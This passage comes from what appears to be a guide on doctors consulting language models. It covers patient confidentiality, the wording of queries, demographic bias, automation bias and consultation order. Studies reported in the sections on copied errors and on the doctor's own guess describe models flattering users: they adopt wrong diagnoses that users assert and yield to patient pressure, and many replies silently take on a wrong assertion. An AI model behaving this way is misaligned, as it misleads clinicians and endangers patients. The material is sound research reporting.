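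The chatbot on the GP's phone is harder to resist. The studies that compared general and specialised tools give no good reason to think it would do worse on this question. But no one at the practice has checked it, and the GP would be sending a patient's details to a company with which the practice has no contract. So the GP uses the approved tool.

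## What to tell the model about the patient

The GP in the invented case has opened the practice's approved tool and must now decide which details about the patient to include, given the duty of confidentiality, and how to word them, since the wording can skew the answer.

### What identifies a patient

Doctors must keep what patients tell them confidential, partly because patients who fear exposure hold back facts that matter. The duty covers anything that could identify the patient, whether a name or a combination of ordinary facts. Thousands of British women are 46 and breathless, but only one of them may also be the vet in a certain village and have a certain rare disease. A neighbour could recognise her from that description.

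In the United States, the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) lets a hospital treat information as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier and knows of no way that the rest could identify the patient. The identifiers include names, street addresses, phone numbers, record numbers and any date about the patient more exact than a year. A hospital can instead have a statistical expert certify that the risk of identification is very small.

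The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such list. It protects all information about a person whom somebody could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use, and it gives health data extra protection. The law therefore still covers data in which a code replaces the patient's name, as long as someone holds the key to the code. Britain kept the same definition of personal data when it left the EU.

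Removing patients' names can do little to protect their privacy, as an incident at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York shows. In September 2026 the institution learned that people doing radiology research had entered patients' information into AI tools without permission. According to Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, the data contained no names, addresses or phone numbers but did include record numbers, dates and diagnoses. Weill Cornell told the public that the uploads had violated its privacy policies.

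### Public chatbots and tools under contract

When a doctor types into a public chatbot, the company's terms govern what happens to the text. The company may store it and, depending on the settings, train future models on it. An approved tool should come with a contract. Under GDPR, that contract must require the company to process the data only on the practice's instructions, keep them secure, and delete or return them when the service ends. HIPAA requires a similar contract, called a business associate agreement.

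Without a contract, the doctor has little control over text already sent. Weill Cornell asked for its data to be deleted. Loma Linda University Health (2026), a Californian hospital group, did the same after a file reached an outside AI platform during an approved research study. The file may have included a record number, a birth date and orthopaedic details. Johns Hopkins had to alert 3,182 patients after one worker uploaded data to an unapproved tool (Diaz, 2026). At least two of these three incidents arose in research rather than from a doctor asking about a diagnosis, but the same rules protect a single patient's notes. UR Medicine (2026), the University of Rochester's health system, tells its staff never to enter protected health information into public AI tools.

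Spain's health ministry takes the same position in *Orientaciones para profesionales sanitarios en el uso de la IA*, a guide for health professionals from its Secretaría General de Salud Digital, Información e Innovación del SNS that drew press coverage in August 2026. Under the guide, entering patients' personal data into a tool not authorised for health care is a serious infringement. Doctors may enter anonymised information, provided it identifies nobody directly or indirectly. But the guide also rules out using AI without a CE mark to support a diagnosis, so anonymising the data solves only the privacy problem.

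The Medical Council of New Zealand addresses both approved and public tools. It says the technology must not share patient-identifiable information outside the care setting, and doctors should check that adequate safeguards are in place. Some sharing also requires the patient's consent. In Britain, the BMJ has published six rules for doctors, which Бахарев (2026) summarises for Russian readers in *Шесть правил безопасного использования ИИ в работе врача*. One rule forbids entering identifying details into a public or unapproved system.

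For most patients, these rules don't hinder diagnosis, because a name, an address and a record number don't help explain why someone is breathless. Rare diseases are the exception. The model may need an unusual combination of findings to reach the diagnosis, but that combination may also identify the patient. Models have helped doctors most with rare diseases, so the patients who would gain most from a full description are also the easiest to identify from one. A doctor should describe such a patient fully only to a tool under contract.

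### Gaps, copied errors and the doctor's own guess

A model has only the information about the patient that it receives as text. If the GP doesn't mention the patient's legs, the text doesn't show whether they were normal or unexamined. The model may also answer without a follow-up question about what's missing. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed models' answers to patients' questions and found that when a patient assumed a diagnosis, such as lymphoma, the answers tended to discuss lymphoma with no initial questions about the other symptoms.

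Emphasis can mislead a model even when the description leaves nothing out. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had a simulated patient present 1,273 exam cases to six models, once with a balanced account and once as someone who believed in a wrong diagnosis and stressed whatever fitted it, while still mentioning the rest. Accuracy was 7 to 39 percentage points lower with the slanted account. GPT-4o, the best of the six, dropped from 82.3% to 73.8%. These are old models, and a doctor's summary should be less slanted than this patient's story, but doctors also tend to stress the findings that fit what they already suspect.

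A tool built into the patient record may also read notes that the doctor has not looked at for years. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) points out that staff can copy a diagnostic error from one note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. Under the BMJ's rules, doctors should check the information that goes into a system, especially if software copied it there.

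The easiest mistake is to put the suspected diagnosis in the question. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) measured the effect in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*. They gave each of 200 cases of mouth and jaw disease to five models three times, in separate sessions. The first version asked only for the most likely diagnosis. The second added that the finding was thought to be associated with a particular wrong diagnosis, which two specialists had judged plausible. The third attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist radiologist.

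Average accuracy was 58.8% with the neutral question and 35.5% when the question included a wrong diagnosis backed by a specialist. All five models did worse with either kind of hint. Gemini 3, the most accurate on the neutral question, fell from 65% to 32.5%. In the specialist version, the models rated themselves about as confident when wrong as when right. The researchers asked each question only once. They also left the models' extra reasoning modes off, which may have made the effect larger.

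Their hints were always wrong, but a GP's guess is often right. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested both wrong and right hints on 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. When a sentence merely asserted the wrong answer, GPT-5.4 chose that answer 49% of the time. It did so 21% of the time when given fabricated clinical evidence for the same wrong answer. The model chose the right answer more than 88% of the time when the sentence asserted it.

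If a model agrees with about nine in ten correct guesses and half of wrong ones, as these figures suggest, its agreement roughly doubles the odds that a guess is right. A positive D-dimer raises the odds of a clot by about as much, and an increase of that size would do little to settle an uncertain diagnosis. A doctor's guess may sway the model more than these averages suggest, because GPT-5.4 followed wrong assertions far more often when they were credited to an authority than when they were credited to a patient. The reply is unlikely to reveal this influence. In a subset of the questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's replies did not mention the wrong assertion, and 61% of those replies had adopted it.

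*The Patient Is Always Right* (2026) reports that newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, still changed their leading diagnosis to the patient's mistaken one in 23.2% of conversations on average, after three rounds of pressure. The rate was 32.1% when the mistaken diagnosis closely resembled the true one.

Telling the model to beware of bias does not reliably reduce its bias. Zuo and colleagues tried three such instructions, and the gains were small and inconsistent. It is safer for the doctor to leave out their own guess and ask an open question. The doctor loses nothing by this, since the reason for consulting a model is to learn what it would suggest without seeing that guess.

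### Descriptions that change the advice

Details such as a patient's race, income or housing can also change the model's answer, even when they have no bearing on the disease. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same case many times and changing only one such detail.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a 2025 study in which Omar and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified these differences, which appeared in all nine models. Doctors use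 advanced imaging to find clots in the lung, so a similar bias in general practice could mean that a poor patient with a clot doesn't get the scan that would have found it.

A later study, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, estimated the size of these effects from 136,000 answers by ten models about patients with bowel complaints. The odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 49% higher if the patient was described as having a low income, and 63% higher if the patient was Black and homeless. If a model recommends the assessment for 10% of patients in the comparison group, odds 49% higher would raise that figure to about 14%.

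The diagnosis can change too. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that altering only the patient's demographic details significantly changed the rank of the experts' preferred diagnosis in 58% of cases with two of the models and 26% with the third. In the most extreme example, a patient with an anxiety or panic attack, Qwen included that diagnosis among its top three in 98.3% of answers if the patient had little education and 30.8% if the patient was highly educated. Panic also causes breathlessness, so a similar bias could hurt a patient who has a clot.

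### What fairness asks of one doctor

The Medical Council of New Zealand applies the duty of justice to AI by telling doctors to take care that hidden biases in the technology don't lead to unfair treatment or worsen existing inequities. These biases are hard to spot because the doctor sees only one patient and one answer. If a model recommends a mental health assessment for a homeless patient with stomach pain, the advice may look sensible. To see the bias, the doctor would need to compare it with the answer the model would have given for the same patient with a home.

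The Spanish ministry's guide tells professionals to stop using a tool and report it if they notice warning signs of bias, such as results that differ between demographic groups or a tendency to favour certain diagnoses. That is reasonable advice for a hospital, but a GP will seldom see enough patients to notice these signs. A researcher would need more than 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 14%. Only an institution that pools many doctors' cases can expect to find a bias of that size.

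An individual doctor can, however, test a model in a way that is impossible with a human colleague. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that nobody can observe how a human patient's diagnosis would have gone had the patient been someone else, whereas a doctor can give a model the same case twice with one detail changed. A GP with a puzzling patient could ask once with the patient's housing included and once without. A model's answers can vary even when the question stays the same, so one difference proves little, and repeating each version several times would take too long in most consultations. The test makes most sense when the GP suspects that a social detail is driving the advice.

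The more practical step is to leave out details that have no bearing on the diagnosis. But a GP can't leave out every social fact. Living in a crowded hostel, for example, raises the risk of tuberculosis, and a GP who omitted it for the sake of fairness could miss the disease in a patient with a cough. The GP should include a social fact if they could explain to a colleague which disease it makes more or less likely.

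Asking the model to be fair may backfire by leading it to add demographic details that weren't in the question. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) found that, averaged over 47 models, an instruction to consider equity raised the share of answers with such details from 0.7% to 33.1%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 72.8% to 72.0%.

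### A poor query and a better one

Suppose the patient is a woman whose record lists asthma, and the GP learns during the consultation that she took a long flight five weeks ago. The GP could write either of these queries.

| Poor query | Better query |
|---|---|
| Jane Holt, born 4 March 1980, known asthmatic, out of work and anxious. Breathless for three weeks. Probably her asthma, do you agree? | Woman aged 46. Three weeks of breathlessness on exertion, some wheeze in the evenings by her account. No cough, fever or chest pain. Pulse 94, oxygen 97%, chest clear, legs not swollen or tender. Nine-hour flight five weeks ago. No earlier clot, cancer, recent operation or bed rest. Not pregnant, takes no medicines. The record lists asthma, but no breathing test has confirmed it. What could explain this? Give the findings for and against each diagnosis. |

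The better query omits the name and birth date. The practice's contract may well allow the tool to handle them, but GDPR limits the use of personal data to what the purpose requires, and neither is needed for a diagnosis. The query keeps her age and sex because they affect which diseases are likely.

The flight matters because sitting still for many hours slightly raises the risk of a clot. A GP who is already thinking of asthma could easily leave the flight out. The normal findings matter too, because without them the prompt doesn't show that the GP looked for a swollen leg and asked about an earlier clot.

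A GP finds that the label "known asthmatic" in a patient's record is a copied error. Years ago a colleague wrote "possible asthma" after a winter cough, and later notes dropped the "possible". Leaving the diagnosis out of the query isn't enough, because the tool also reads the record, so the GP states in the query how weak the evidence is. The GP should also correct the record.

Being out of work doesn't change the probability of any of the likely diagnoses, and "anxious" is the GP's impression of someone who can't get her breath. If she had described attacks of panic, they would belong in the query as symptoms. In the last change, the GP asks an open question instead of seeking agreement, and requests findings for and against each diagnosis to check against the patient.

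The GP sends the better query, and the model cites the flight as its reason for ranking a clot second.

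## How wrong advice changes a doctor's diagnosis

The GP in the invented case must decide how much weight to give the model's suggestion of a clot. Doctors often give a machine's advice too much weight. Several experiments have measured how much accuracy doctors lose when the advice is wrong, and the newest use language models.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a doctor follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a doctor overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the invented patient is breathless because heavy periods have caused anaemia, which a blood count would show, but the model lists asthma first. If the GP had doubted the old asthma label but now prescribes an inhaler and looks no further, that is an error of commission. If the model leaves anaemia off the list and the GP forgets the blood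 count they would normally have ordered, that is an error of omission. Omissions are harder to catch because the GP has no listed diagnosis to question.

*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious diseases, predicts errors of both omission and commission. Its example of commission is a doctor who starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has cryptococcal disease, a fungal infection.

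Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. People using automated systems there overlooked problems the systems failed to flag and acted on the systems' wrong advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Attention, workload and trust

The usual explanation starts with attention. People have a limited amount and give less of it to whatever a machine seems to be handling, so a GP who reads a plausible list of diagnoses may stop searching for others and move on. Parasuraman and Manzey made the argument about attention in a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. They found that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot else to think about, as a GP with a full waiting room does.

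The more doctors trust a model, the less checking seems necessary, and some of that trust is reasonable. A GP who has found a model right nineteen times out of twenty has good grounds to check it less closely, but the wrong answer looks much like the others. The registration of a trial in Pakistan, on the trials site Veeva, lists two other reasons doctors may check less: fatigue and diffusion of responsibility, the feeling that the tool shares the blame for a mistake.

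There is less evidence than theory about how workload affects doctors' responses to wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples 560 times with AI advice. In 38 of these estimates, about 7%, the expert had correctly judged whether the share was above 25% but then followed wrong advice. Right advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. The sample was too small for a formal test of either result.

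Language models may make the problem worse because they write well. An older program that reads heart traces prints a line or two, whereas a language model's wrong answer can come with a paragraph of reasons in good medical English. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports that 17 of 22 interviewees worried about answers that were wrong but confident. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show, for instance in "the uncertainty in their voice", but that when AI is confidently wrong, "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it."

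A diagnosis in words probably takes more work to check than a mark on a scan. In a review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that a radiologist can check a mark by looking at that spot, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. It is also plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but Sánchez found no study that directly tested this.

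### Experiments with medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying breast images. Beside each image was a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

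| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and they still lost almost half their accuracy. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so the drop combines the harm of a bad suggestion with the loss of a good one. Real systems are also wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

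Experience protected readers better against wrong AI advice in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The AI had marked aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers correctly called these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with and without it.

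Advice that misses a disease can be just as damaging. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. They also correctly cleared 326 of 379 healthy women with AI, compared with 255 without it. Half the women in that study had cancer, far more than in real screening, so neither the loss nor the gain would be the same size in practice.

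*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing clinicians why an AI model gave its answer improves their diagnoses. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray it had relied on.

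The researchers also built deliberately biased models. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted the bones because bone density indicates age. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour explains that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. Clinicians who see a heatmap over the collarbones will notice the bias only if they ask why a pneumonia model would use that area.

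This is a problem for Berz's proposal that a doctor's duty to follow a tool should depend on whether the doctor can interpret its answer. But heatmaps are crude explanations, and a language model can explain its answers in words.

### Language models with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and were free to consult suggestions from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For 22 of them, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

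Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which doctors had received the flawed suggestions. They gave credit for the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

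The model gave bad advice on only three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the average loss on a case with bad advice was about 28 points, twice the average across all six. A model that gave bad advice on one case in ten would then lower doctors' scores by about 3 points overall, compared with a model that never did. But rare errors may be harder to spot than frequent ones, because a doctor who has just seen two bad suggestions will be on guard for a third. The trial can't show whether this would outweigh the benefit of fewer errors.

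The trial was also small, with 44 physicians and six cases, and scores varied widely between cases. Every group used a model and had received the training, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice or whether the training helped. GPT-4o's age matters less here because the researchers planted the errors. Twenty hours of AI training did not fully protect these physicians from flawed advice. The later *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a test of one possible remedy on 72 physicians.

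### When the answer comes with citations

The best measurements of how doctors treat right and wrong advice come from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines, a textbook and case reports, then answers questions with links to the passages it used. The physicians in this study saw a version that used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

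Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. For each question, they first gave their own answer. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported it, and decided whether to keep or change their own. The errors were CORA's own, not planted, and the physicians did not know in advance that there would be any.

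Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with CORA. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across all 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, which is better than physicians did with its help. In Goh's trial, physicians using GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-4 alone.

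Chanda and colleagues then separated the decisions in which the advice could have made a difference. In 171 of them the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physician switched in 110, an adoption rate of 64.3%. In 48 the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician held firm in 31, a resistance rate of 64.6%. A doctor who simply obeyed the machine would have an adoption rate near 100% and a resistance rate near zero. These physicians were using judgement, but they gave up a correct answer about one time in three when CORA contradicted it. (That accounts for 17 of the 23 right answers they lost. In the other six, CORA had agreed with them and they changed their minds anyway.)

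The citations made a large difference in both directions:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate, when CORA was right | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resistance rate, when CORA was wrong | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians were sensible to pay attention to the citations. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The danger is the few wrong answers that also appeared to have support. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact that would make the answer correct. Physicians who thought they saw support for a wrong answer gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

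With only 23 cases, the resistance rate with an apparently supportive citation could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomly assign good citations to answers. Physicians who were already persuaded by an answer may have been more inclined to see support in the cited passage, in which case the apparent support was partly a result of persuasion rather than its cause. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the result is observational and call for experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

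Some of the 11.8-point gain may come from thinking about the question twice, because no group reconsidered without CORA. The physicians also could not look anything up. The questions had fixed options, so a physician could not leave out a diagnosis, as can happen when physicians write their own list.

### Lists against step-by-step reasoning

The format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and a scan. One group had no help. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in one format, either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step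 reasoning.

The model's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help. A single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list by 2.5, but either of these smaller gains could be due to chance. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, the radiologists' own diagnosis matched it in 63% of cases if its justification was sound and in 80% if the justification was also wrong. When the model gave a wrong single diagnosis, they matched it in 25% of cases with a sound justification and 31% with a wrong one. They matched the wrong diagnosis from step-by-step reasoning in 30% of cases.

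It is surprising that a ranked list with reasons did worst, because doctors learn to think this way to avoid settling too early on one diagnosis. It is also roughly what the GP in the invented case asked for. One possible explanation is that five diagnoses, each with a neat justification, look like the result of a careful search, so the radiologist feels less need to do another. When the model reasons step by step, it makes specific claims about the scan, which the radiologist can check against the image.

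The comparison is not quite fair, however. GPT-4's first choice was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 65% when it made a list, so part of the gap comes from this difference in accuracy. The wrong answers also came from partly different cases, some of which radiologists may have misdiagnosed even without GPT-4's advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, though those cases also left the least room for an advantage. A GP therefore has some reason to be wary of lists, but not a strong reason to stop asking for them.

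### How an average gain includes new errors

The adoption and resistance rates make it possible to work out when a model helps on balance. For example, a doctor working alone might correctly diagnose 70% of 1,000 patients, and a model 85%. This assumes that their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong about the patients the doctor misdiagnoses.

- For 595 patients (0.70 × 0.85), both are right and the diagnosis stands.
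- For 255 (0.30 × 0.85), the doctor is wrong and the model is right. The doctor adopts the advice 64.3% of the time, so 164 patients gain a correct diagnosis.
- For 105 (0.70 × 0.15), the doctor is right and the model is wrong. The doctor resists 64.6% of the time, so 68 patients keep the correct diagnosis and 37 lose it.
- For 45 (0.30 × 0.15), both are wrong, and the diagnosis stays wrong.

The doctor is now right for 595 + 164 + 68 = 827 patients, or about 83%. If *d* is the doctor's unaided accuracy, *m* the model's accuracy, *a* the adoption rate and *r* the resistance rate, the general formula is:

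assisted accuracy = *dm* + (1 − *d*)*ma* + *d*(1 − *m*)*r*

The model helps on balance if the patients who gain a correct diagnosis outnumber those who lose one:

(1 − *d*)*ma* > *d*(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*)

Solving for *m* gives the accuracy that the model must exceed:

*m* > *d*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*d*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)*a*]

The break-even accuracy for this doctor is 0.248 ÷ (0.248 + 0.193), or about 56%. A model that is right less often makes the doctor's diagnoses less accurate, even though the doctor rejects most of its wrong advice. This threshold depends heavily on how accurate the doctor already is. The table uses the same adoption and resistance rates and a model that is right 85% of the time.

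| Doctor's unaided accuracy | Patients per 1,000 who gain a correct diagnosis | Patients who lose one | Net change | Accuracy the model must exceed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 164 | 37 | +127 | 56% |
| 80% | 109 | 42 | +67 | 69% |
| 90% | 55 | 48 | +7 | 83% |
| 95% | 27 | 50 | −23 | 91% |

A doctor who is right 95% of the time has few errors for the model to correct and many correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change. This is a reason not to ask a model about every patient, since GPs already diagnose many common complaints correctly. The argument is weaker than the table suggests, because the model is probably also right more often on easy cases, and doctors who are sure of a diagnosis might resist bad advice better than Chanda's physicians did, though nobody knows whether they do.

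The assumption of independent errors doesn't quite hold either. In Chanda's study, CORA was wrong in 20% of the decisions that the physicians had got wrong and in 9% of those they had got right, presumably because some questions were hard for everyone. This overlap means that the model can correct fewer of the doctor's errors, but also that fewer patients lose a correct diagnosis. At the extreme, where the model errs only on patients whom the doctor also gets wrong, nobody loses a correct diagnosis and the gain for the first doctor in the table shrinks from 127 patients to 96. Models tend to agree with guesses, so a doctor who includes a wrong guess in the query can increase the overlap and lose part of the benefit of asking.

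### Whether doctors in practice follow the model

Much of the evidence so far comes from doctors who knew their mistakes would not harm patients. The largest test in real clinics of whether doctors copy from a chatbot found no copying. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviewed patients before their appointment and gave the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests.

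If the specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions, their notes should have differed between patients who had used it and patients who hadn't. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference in any of five parts of the notes, including diagnosis and treatment. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 valued its diagnostic suggestions, so they weren't ignoring its reports.

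The result is reassuring about wholesale copying but provides little evidence about the effect of wrong advice. The reports contained no planted errors, and they explicitly conflicted with the specialists' notes in fewer than 6% of cases, partly because specialists had left many notes blank. Specialists therefore had few chances to abandon a correct diagnosis, and a comparison of whole sets of notes could easily miss them. The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds on each report.

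Other evidence suggests that doctors in practice ignore good advice at least as readily as they accept bad advice. The Kenyan clinical officers fully followed few of the red alerts, although reviewers rated most of the alerts sound. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes 45 cancers that second readers missed, including 13 where they had dismissed a correct AI flag.

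Automation bias also occurs with real patients, however. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The effect may have less to do with machines than its name suggests. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, but some were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. GPs run a similar risk when they phone a confident colleague, and that isn't considered a reason to stop consulting colleagues.

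A tool can do more good than harm even when doctors are prone to this bias. Sánchez's strongest example is a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with 105,934 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI.

### Whose patients pay for the gain

In the worked example, consulting the model leaves 164 patients per 1,000 better off and 37 others worse off. The doctor had already reached the right diagnosis for those 37 and would have kept it without the model's advice. Beneficence favours consulting the model, while non-maleficence requires the doctor to take the harm to those 37 seriously.

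Doctors accept trade-offs like this all the time. They prescribe blood thinners, which prevent deaths from clots but cause some fatal bleeding, because the benefits outweigh the harms. Once a doctor has given the drug, though, the doctor has little control over whether that patient bleeds. A model's wrong suggestion does no harm until the doctor acts on it or stops considering other diagnoses because of it, and at that point the doctor can still examine the patient and review the findings that supported the original diagnosis. So the model's good average can justify consulting it, but can't by itself justify changing a particular patient's diagnosis. The ethicist Daniel Sokol, whose 2026 article Sánchez cites, holds that a doctor should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than that the system produced it.

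If only the total number of correct diagnoses matters, there is a good case for always following the model. A doctor who always followed a model that is right 85% of the time would diagnose 850 of 1,000 patients correctly, compared with 827 when the doctor decides case by case whether to follow it. But this argument depends on the 85% figure, and a GP almost never has such a figure for patients like the one in the room. It also treats all errors as equally serious. Always following the model would mean a wrong diagnosis for 105 patients whom the doctor had already diagnosed correctly, and if a few of them had clots in the lung, more patients could die even though more were diagnosed correctly.

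The World Medical Association supports a physician-in-the-loop rule. AHRQ, the American agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this rule assumes people review AI output well and consistently, and that they don't always do so. The physicians in Chanda's study reviewed every answer with the sources in front of them, and still accepted about a third of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct diagnosis. A hospital that treats a doctor's review as proof of safety is therefore relying on a check that fails fairly often.

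The doctor in the worked example diagnoses 700 of the 1,000 patients correctly alone and 827 with the model's help. A doctor who adopted all the model's right advice and resisted all its wrong advice would be correct for 955, missing only the 45 whom both doctor and model get wrong. That is 128 more correct diagnoses, so about half of what this doctor could gain from the model depends on telling its good advice from its bad.

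## Checking the advice and settling a disagreement

The GP in the invented case has a ten-minute appointment and a list of possible diagnoses with a clot in second place, but puts the chance of a clot at 1%. There are several ways to check the list, some of which researchers have tested, and all of them take time that the GP could spend on the patient.

### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

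A doctor who reads the model's list before forming an opinion risks anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer they see. The obvious precaution is to write down a diagnosis before asking the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared consulting the model before and after making a diagnosis in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work on the same six written cases that Goh and colleagues had used. The model was GPT-4, with long instructions to list five diagnoses of its own, compare them with the physician's and criticise each one. Twenty-seven physicians read the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using their usual resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the model, and then kept or revised those answers.

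Physicians averaged 75% on their own first answers, 82% after consulting the model and 85% when the model went first. The model alone averaged 87%. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a gap much under 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (1.1 to 16). Answering before consulting the model did not help physicians' scores and may have hurt them.

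One likely reason is that the model anchors too, and a second opinion that copies the first is of little use. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, but in only 3% when the model did, even though it had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers.

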